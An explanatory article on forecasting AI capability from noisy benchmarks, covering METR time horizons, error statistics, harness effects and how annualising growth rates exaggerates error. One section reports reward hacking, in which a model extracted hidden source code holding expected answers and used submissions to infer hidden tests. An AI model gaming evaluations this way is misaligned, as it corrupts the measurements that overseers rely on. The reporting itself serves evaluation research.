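# Projecting AI capability trends from short windows of noisy benchmark results

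## What does a projection of AI capability start from?

A projection of AI capability is a forecast of what future AI systems will be able to do. The forecaster measures how fast earlier systems improved and assumes that rate will continue. The measurements nearly always come from benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI models. Companies release new models every few weeks or months, so people often measure the rate over a short window, sometimes less than a year. They then state it as growth per year or as a doubling time.

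In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimated that the model could complete software tasks that take a human programmer about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that this was twice the figure for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. Five days after METR added the new model to its chart, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a reaction that had gone from feverish to panicked. But METR's error range for the model was very wide, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

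The assumed doubling time can move a forecast by more than a year. If the 12-hour figure is correct, models are 3.8 doublings away from managing a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. If the figure doubles every seven months, they will get there in April 2028. With a doubling every four months the date is May 2027, and at the pace of the step from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6 it would have been autumn 2026. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* makes the general point that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen. Many people make this calculation from METR's chart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes that judgement while criticising the chart. According to The Indian Express,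 Wall Street investors study it too, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the curve keeps climbing.

Safety decisions also depend on the rate. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), explains that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. In November, after eleven weeks inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones'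 *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected alarmed responses from several forecasters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

### How METR measures a time horizon

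The 12 hours are a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability (50% unless another is given). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

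METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. One short task, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. A long one, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, takes about eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is an average on the log scale. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, not two and a half. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks and more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and tested Opus 4.6 on that version. It contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of them. *On the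 estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of task lengths across the whole suite are experts' estimates rather than measured times. Human timings are therefore scarcest for the longest tasks, the range in which Opus 4.6 falls.

Next, the AI model attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's later practice. A program called a scaffold gives the model tools such as a command line. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the success threshold at human performance, so a near miss counts as a failure. Staff also review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task.

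METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in their study, Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. These figures imply a β close to 1 (with natural logarithms), and when β = 1 the formula simplifies to P = h / (h + t). A model with this β has an 80% chance of success on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, and a 20% chance on tasks four times as long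 as that horizon.

The 50% is an average over different tasks, and a model's success rate on most single tasks is far from 50%. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon it put at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon as the human completion time at which a model solves half the tasks of that length drawn from some distribution. The same model can therefore have a different horizon on a different distribution of tasks.

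Analysts turn horizons into a rate by ordering them by release date. Many models are cheap or specialised and were never meant to set a new high score, so analysts usually keep a frontier series, which contains only the scores of models that beat every earlier model at release. This series is short. Of the 14 models that METR re-estimated in January 2026, 11 were on the frontier. The series also has gaps because METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. Beside its chart, METR lists recent models without a horizon, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

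The main alternative is a capabilities index, which gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI, the index of the research organisation Epoch AI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α · (C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that depends on how varied the benchmark's tasks are. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so two models that never took the same test can be compared through the tests each shares with other models. The curve is the same as METR's, but the difficulties come from the AI scores themselves rather than from human working time. The index can therefore cover many more kinds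 of task, but its unit has no everyday meaning, and its zero point is the difficulty of one arbitrarily chosen benchmark. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, on which METR found a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Growth on a log scale

The vertical axis of METR's chart is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from six to twelve. GPT-2 could do tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours, a ratio of 5,400 by Lee's count. On an ordinary axis, nearly the whole history would lie flat along the bottom. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on a log axis, and the slope is its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to the models of 2019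 to early 2025 and found a doubling time of 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249).

The same slope can be stated as a log growth rate, a yearly growth factor or a doubling time. The log growth rate is the change in the natural logarithm of the quantity per year. If a horizon grows from y₀ to y₁ in T years, the log growth rate is g = ln(y₁ / y₀) / T. The horizon then multiplies by e^g each year and doubles every 0.693 / g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. For example, a horizon that doubles every four months doubles three times a year, so it multiplies by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 each year and has a log growth rate of 3 × 0.693, or 2.08.

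| Doubling time | Log growth rate (per year) | Growth over one year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.69 | 2 times |
| 7 months | 1.19 | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 2.08 | 8 times |
| 3 months | 2.77 | 16 times |

Doubling times are easy to misjudge because a one-month change matters more when the doubling time is short. Shortening a doubling time from twelve months to eleven raises yearly growth only from a factor of 2 to 2.1, but shortening it from four months to three raises yearly growth from a factor of 8 to 16. "Twice as fast" normally means that the log growth rate doubles, which halves the doubling time and squares the yearly growth factor. A horizon that used to grow by a factor of 2.8 a year would then grow by a factor of 8.

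A capabilities index can be plotted on a linear axis because it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon. For models with both measures, Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon in minutes is approximately e^(3.69 C − 4.58), where C is the index score. This relation explains 85% of the variation in log horizons. The frontier on their index rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That corresponds to the time horizon growing 7.6-fold each year, or doubling about every four months.

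A straight line on the log axis tracks how long tasks take humans, though, which is an imperfect guide to how hard they are for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relation between the two from the data and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. In their analysis, the jump from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than the jump from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold. Fast progress on the chart may therefore partly reflect a range of task lengths where longer tasks are not much harder for AI.

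### Trend and irregular component

Economists have long had to read growth from bumpy monthly figures, and economic statisticians handle the problem by splitting a series into parts:

series = trend + seasonal + irregular

The trend is the part that persists from one period to the next. The seasonal part repeats at the same time every year, like the rise in retail sales before Christmas. The irregular component is what remains after removing both, and it consists of measurement error and one-off events such as a strike or a cold spell. For quantities that grow by multiples, statisticians usually add the parts on the log scale. Neither Kwa and colleagues nor Ho and colleagues fit a seasonal term to AI models, which leaves a trend and an irregular component. The irregular component of a time horizon includes chance in which tasks are in the suite and how the runs went, as well as real but temporary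 events, such as one company's unusually successful training run.

A projection should extend only the trend, but the chart shows the sum of the trend and an irregular component. The step from about 6 hours to 12 in two months could therefore be explained in two ways. If the trend at the time was a doubling every four months, it would have taken the frontier from 6 hours to 8.5, and the irregular component would account for the remaining factor of 1.4. That factor is small beside METR's error range for Opus 4.6, and an estimate for GPT-5.2 that was somewhat too low would produce the same step. Alternatively, the trend itself could have steepened to a doubling every two months, or 64 times a year, with no contribution from the irregular component. Both explanations fit the two observations perfectly, but they lead to different forecasts because only the trend carries forward.

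### From a past rate to a forecast

More data and better statistics can separate trend from noise and so improve the estimate of how fast capability grew, but they do not settle whether it will keep growing at that rate. The METR method does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian stress that the exponential growth is an entirely empirical pattern. Nothing in the fit explains why it should continue. Kwa and colleagues extended their line to a horizon of one working month and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031, and they listed future changes in the growth rate as a further uncertainty. Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolation to October 2028 naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told a reporter, whose article appeared in The Indian Express, that she was not sure how long the trend would continue.

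An argument that the trend will continue has to rest on evidence about its causes, such as the supply of computing power, data and research ideas. METR looked for such evidence at Anthropic and saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next twelve months. But Infobae notes that METR changed its understanding of the possible obstacles several times during the assessment and had no confidence in that conclusion.

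A forecaster who projects from benchmark scores to real work must also assume that progress on the test carries over. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, which most jobs lack. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its internal use of AI to argue that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models complete at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. METR has begun to test this gap itself, using a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The exponential growth continued for some capabilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but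 when METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

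## How noisy is a single benchmark result?

The first source of the irregular component in a capability series is the measurement of each model. The simplest measurement is a percentage score, the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model passes. A model that scores 50% on one set of tasks might have scored 45% or 56% on another, equally good set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies standard survey statistics to this problem by treating the tasks as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The model's true score is the share of the whole pool it would pass, and the benchmark score differs from it by an amount that depends on which tasks were drawn.

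### The standard error of a percentage score

Let p be the true score. On one randomly drawn task the model scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of that result, which is its average squared distance from p, works out to p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so the total over n tasks has a variance of n · p(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get an average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p) / n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the random error:

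SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 50% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. The standard error is smaller for scores closer to 0% or 100%, and falls to 3 points at a score of 90%.

These errors are large compared with the differences that people discuss. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. The second is not reliably better, even if each model gives the same answers every time. Someone who cares only about those 100 questions can ignore this error, but a forecaster can't, because they want to know about ability in general.

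The interval also assumes that the error follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this assumption works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but fails for small ones. For example, if a model passes 20 tasks out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true score of 86% would pass all 20 about one time in twenty.

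### Why related tasks and repeated runs add less than their number suggests

The formula counts every task as a fresh piece of evidence. Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for surveys that sample whole schools or villages:

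SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here s_ic is the score on task i in group c, and s̄ is the average over all tasks. The sum runs over every pair of different tasks within the same group. A pair adds to the error when both scores are above average or both are below it. If scores within a group are uncorrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If tasks in a group always have the same score, each group counts as a single task.

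Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one (1.34 points against 0.44). On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, it was almost twice as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

When every group has m tasks and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the clustered formula simplifies to the unclustered variance multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. Suppose the 100 tasks from the earlier example form 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. The design effect is then 3, and the standard error rises from 5 points to 8.7. The 100 tasks contain about as much information as 33 unrelated ones.

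Repeated runs of one task form a group too. An AI model's answers are partly random, so it can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and evaluators often run each task several times. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this helps. They tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, running each problem five times with each of two versions of the prompt, for 15,840 runs in all. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744, which gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.744 = 3.98. A model's 495 runs under one prompt therefore provide about as much information as 124 independent runs. An analyst who treats all 495 as independent gets an interval about half as wide as it should be. With correct intervals,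 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

More repetition cannot fix this, because the variance of the average score has two parts:

Var = (σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N

N is the number of problems, and R is the number of runs per problem. σ_b² measures how much the chance of success differs between problems, and μ_w measures how much results vary between runs of the same problem. Increasing R reduces only the contribution from μ_w. Zhou and colleagues calculated that even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that would gain most.

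Those percentages apply to one benchmark at a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Repetition helps more when many problems are of medium difficulty. In an example from Miller, where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running every question a second time reduces the variance by a third, and unlimited runs would reduce it by two thirds. Setting the temperature to zero in that example would give each question a fixed result, but the variance would be as large as with a single random run, and repetition could not reduce it.

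METR's time-horizon data have the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent given task length, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on most tasks of around two hours are typical.

METR allows for both kinds of grouping in its confidence intervals. Its 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks each, and a task in a large family counts for less in the fit. METR builds the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. METR fits the curve to this sample and records the horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. Its width shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened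 to be in the suite.

### What else moves a time horizon

In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how much its time horizons depend on the analyst's choices. Task selection mattered most, often moving a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The published intervals account for task selection but not for the other sources of error, most of which would lower the recent figures.

| Change to METR's method | Effect on the 50% horizons of recent models |
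|---|---|
| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Fit other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | About 30% lower for frontier models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower |
| Use only the unpublished tasks | Mostly within 5 to 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |

The task lengths are noisy because people differ in how fast they work. METR used tasks that several people had completed to estimate that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true length. The experts' estimates, which make up 29% of all lengths, are less accurate, with 80% within a factor of four. A task with a true length of four hours could therefore easily be listed at two hours or ten.

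Such errors inflate estimates at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately the ones whose times were overestimated. A model that passes a "16-hour" task may have done only ten hours' worth of work. To estimate the size of this bias, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The result is very uncertain, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

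The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, and for a model near the top of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. When METR counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results.

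The drop on unpublished tasks has another cause. The public tasks, about 15% of the suite, include all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and Opus 4.6 did far better on these five than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. On one of them, training a small chatbot, the success rate rose from 0 to 100%. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR's analyst suspects that the drop just shows how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon.

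### Why the error grows near the top of the suite

A task tells an evaluator most about a model's horizon when the result could go either way. If the slope β of the success curve is known and the tasks are unrelated, the standard error of the logarithm of the horizon h is approximately:

SE(ln h) ≈ 1 / (β · √(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)))

In this formula, p_i is the model's chance of passing task i, and the sum runs over all tasks. A task as long as the horizon adds 0.25 to the sum. With β = 1, a task one sixteenth as long has a 94% chance of success and adds only 0.055.

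With β = 1 and 100 tasks near the horizon, the standard error is 0.2, or about 22% of the horizon, which is equivalent to the 5-point error on a percentage score. With 20 such tasks, the 95% interval extends by a factor of 2.4 in each direction, and with five tasks by a factor of 5.8. In practice, shorter tasks add some information, but some is lost because the slope must also be estimated.

METR has this problem with strong models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report by the news site The Decoder. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

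The intervals also become lopsided. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.7 times the lower limit. The model passes many shorter tasks, which rules out a very low horizon, but only a few failures on long tasks count against a very high one. When a bootstrap sample contains hardly any of those long tasks, the fitted horizon can be far longer than the longest task in the suite. One of the original study's main authors wrote on METR's website that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

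The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has about twice as many tasks of at least eight hours as the original, which narrowed the intervals for recent models considerably. But a skilled person has to spend a day or more on each long task, and the models passed many of the new tasks within months.

### Flawed tasks and scoring rules

Some errors come from the tasks themselves. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks have a broken scorer that rejects correct solutions, a perfect model scores 98%. That hardly affects a 50% horizon, but it would reduce every model's 99% horizon to zero. Instructions can also conflict with the scoring. Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which METR's scoring penalised agents that had followed their instructions to aim for a stated score. Even a sound test is only one definition of success, and METR found that agents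 do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of using an automatic scorer.

Flaws can also raise a score. METR (2026) detected more reward hacking, or cheating, in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

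The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from the same set of runs, so neither the choice of tasks nor chance in the model's answers can explain the differences. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would be a year and a half of progress. The confidence interval for the standard rule, 5 to 40 hours, does not include this uncertainty because the bootstrap applies the same rule in every round.

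None of the three rules is clearly right. A cheating run does not show whether the model could have done the task without cheating, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability and counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding the runs avoids both problems but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, it judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones.

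### The test harness

A score also depends on the harness, the program that connects a model to a benchmark. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games.

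The two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much these settings matter. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text.

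In ARC Prize's tests of Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, the effect of changing the harness varied with the effort level, so an analyst cannot convert scores from one harness to the other by adding a constant. At the highest level, the second harness raised the score by 36 points, from 62.7% to 98.6%. At the low setting, the gain was 80 points, from 17.5% to 98.0%.

OpenAI recommends the settings that its own products use because it says they best match how people use the models. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness because it compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. Both aims are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes the two results side by side, but comparing one model's score under one setup with another model's score under the other is misleading.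 The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best score was 62.7%. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

### Which errors cancel in a comparison

A growth rate depends on the differences between models' scores, so an error that raises or lowers every score by a similar amount has little effect on it. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually easy tasks, for example, every model scores too high, but much of that error cancels when we subtract one score from another. An error in only one model's score doesn't cancel, so it changes the difference by its full amount.

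Paired comparison makes use of this. The analyst compares two models task by task instead of comparing their two averages. For models A and B, the variance of the difference is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is large when both models tend to pass the same tasks. Suppose A passes 50 of 100 tasks and B passes 60 of them. An analyst who ignores the pairing gets a standard error of 7 points for the difference, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance. But suppose the models disagree on only 14 tasks, 12 that only B passes and 2 that only A passes. The paired standard error is then √((0.14 − 0.10²) / 100), or 3.6 points, so the same gap is 2.8 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

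Wang applied paired comparison to every pair of models on many benchmarks. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores was generally about the same as that of a single score. It would be 1.4 times as large if the two scores were unrelated. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 12 points to pass the conventional significance test without pairing, and by 8 points with it. Pairing and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

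Repetition helps much more with paired comparisons than with the single scores that Zhou and colleagues studied. Pairing removes most of the variation in difficulty between questions, which repetition cannot reduce. The remaining error comes mostly from chance in the models' answers. Wang found that, on a set of 500 maths problems, this chance contributed about twice as much error to paired differences as the choice of questions did.

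Trends in time horizons depend on the ratios between horizons, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out. For example, METR averages human times with the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would make them about 25% longer. If every horizon also rose by 25%, the doubling time would stay the same. METR also argues that even errors that vary with task length would hardly change the long-run doubling time, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

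Over a short window this protection is weaker. If the experts' estimates for the longest tasks are systematically too high, the error inflates the newest models' horizons and barely affects earlier ones. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the METR author, pointed out that this could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. METR's correction for noisy task lengths made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. But it cut the horizon of Opus 4.6, at the end of the series, by about a third (0.65 doublings).

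It is unclear how much of the remaining error is shared across models. METR runs its bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals do not show how precisely two models can be compared. The METR author expects intervals for comparisons to be only a bit narrower, and he sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) examined the gaps between METR's fitted curves and the actual results and found that they were correlated within blocks of models. This suggests that errors cancel more fully when comparing some pairs of models than others.

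Cheating is a source of model-specific error because models differ in how often they do it. Unusual strength on a few tasks is another, and it may matter for the jump from about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 to 12 for Opus 4.6. On the unpublished tasks alone, the figure for Opus 4.6 is just over 7 hours. If using only those tasks changes the figure for GPT-5.2 by no more than 10%, as it does for most models, the apparent doubling becomes an increase of 10 to 35%.

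## What does annualising do to the noise?

Analysts who measure growth over a few months usually convert it to an annualised rate. This is the growth over a year that would follow if the growth of the shorter interval kept repeating until the year was full. If a score rises from y₀ to y₁ in d years, the annualised rate is:

r = (y₁ / y₀)^(1/d) − 1

The exponent 1/d is the number of such intervals in a year, 4 for a quarter and 6 for two months. A score that grows by 10% in two months therefore has an annualised rate of 1.1⁶ − 1, or 77%. For fast growth it is easier to drop the "− 1" and state the yearly factor, such as "8 times a year". Taking the logarithm of this factor turns the power 1/d into division by d, which gives the log growth rate again, g = (ln y₁ − ln y₀) / d.

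When growth is slow, annualising roughly multiplies the rate by the number of intervals in a year. An economy that grows by 0.5% a quarter grows by 2.0% a year. Compounding matters far more when growth is fast. A quantity that triples in a quarter grows by 200%. Multiplying that by four would give 800%, but the annualised rate is 3⁴ − 1, or 8,000%. Capability series contain steps of this size, and annualising compounds any error in them in the same way.

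### How a short interval magnifies the error

Suppose the logarithm of each score has a random error with a standard error of s. The variance of each error is then s². If the two errors are independent, their variances add up to 2s², so the change from one score to the next has a standard error of √2·s. Dividing the change by d also divides its error by d:

SE(g) = √2 · s / d

Over a full year, the error of the annual rate equals the error of the change. Over two months, d is 1/6, so the error of the rate is six times the error of the change, or about 8.5s.

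In the earlier example of a suite with 100 tasks near a model's horizon, s was 0.2, or about 22% of the horizon. The table applies that value to pairs of models on a true trend of eightfold growth a year. The rows differ only in the time between the two releases.

| Interval | Standard error of the log growth rate | Range containing 95% of measured yearly factors |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.28 | 4.6 to 14 |
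| 6 months | 0.57 | 2.6 to 24 |
| 3 months | 1.13 | 0.9 to 73 |
| 2 months | 1.70 | 0.3 to 223 |
| 1 month | 3.39 | 0.01 to 6,200 |

These ranges are symmetrical on a log scale, where an error of a given size is as likely to be positive as negative, but they become lopsided when converted back to yearly factors. In the two-month row, the errors at the ends of the range divide or multiply the true factor of 8 by 28. The low end is therefore less than 8 below the true factor, while the high end is 215 above it.

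Annualising multiplies the growth and the error by the same number, so it does not make the underlying comparison any weaker. The comparison is weak because the models had only two months to improve. On this trend, the log of the horizon rises by 0.35 in two months and by 2.08 in a year, but the error in the measured rise is 0.28 over either period. Reporting the two-month change directly would not remove this problem, but it would make it easier to see, because readers would be given growth of 41% with a range from a fall of 19% to a rise of 146%. The annualised figure, "8 times a year", could be mistaken for growth observed over a full year.

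### Why averages of annualised factors come out too high

The lopsided range also biases averages. Suppose the error in a log growth rate is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The measured yearly factor is then 2.72 or 0.37 times the true one. Although the errors average zero, the measured factor averages 1.54 times the true one.

If the log error follows a bell curve with a standard error of v, the average multiplier is:

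E[e^x] = exp(v² / 2)

The result follows from combining two exponents. The bell curve is proportional to exp(−x² / 2v²), so multiplying it by e^x gives the exponent x − x² / 2v², which equals −(x − v²)² / 2v² + v² / 2. The first term describes a bell curve of the same width centred at v². Its area is still 1, so the area under the product is exp(v² / 2).

The average multiplier is 1.65 at v = 1 and 7.4 at v = 2. In the two-month row of the table, v is 1.70 and the multiplier is 4.2. If many teams each measured growth over two months, the average of their yearly factors would be about 34 instead of 8. The median would still be 8. Averaging the log growth rates and converting to a yearly factor only at the end also avoids the bias.

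A single bad measurement can look like a burst of progress followed by a slump. If releases are two months apart and one model's horizon is measured 20% too high, annualising multiplies the yearly growth factor leading up to that model by 1.2⁶, or about 3, and divides the next one by the same amount. On a steady trend of 8 times a year, an analyst would see growth of 24 times a year and then 2.7. The errors cancel in the average of the two log growth rates.

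### How statistical agencies handle it

Economic statisticians know the problem from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. South Africa's statistical agency, Stats SA, used the annualised quarterly rate as its headline figure for many years. It reported growth of 1.5% for the fourth quarter of 2020, which it annualised to 6.3%. Compounding 1.5% over four quarters gives 1.015⁴ − 1, or 6.1%, so the agency presumably used the unrounded rate. Any rate between 1.45% and 1.55% rounds to 1.5%, and these rates annualise to between 5.9% and 6.3%, so annualising magnifies even the rounding error.

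With that release, Stats SA switched its headline figure to plain quarterly growth. It considers annualising useful when growth is steady but misleading in unstable periods, because it exaggerates rates that are unlikely to recur. In 2020, an extreme case, lockdowns shrank the economy sharply in the second quarter, and the economy rebounded in the third.

Singapore dropped annualised rates after the same upheaval. Ho and Fong explain the decision in *Quarterly Gross Domestic Product Growth Rates*, written for the country's statistics department. In the third quarter of 2020, Singapore's GDP rose by 9.4% on the previous quarter, or 43% annualised, but was still 3.9% below its level a year before. Singapore's main measure is growth on the same quarter of the previous year, which avoids seasonal effects, needs fewer revisions and is easier to compare between countries.

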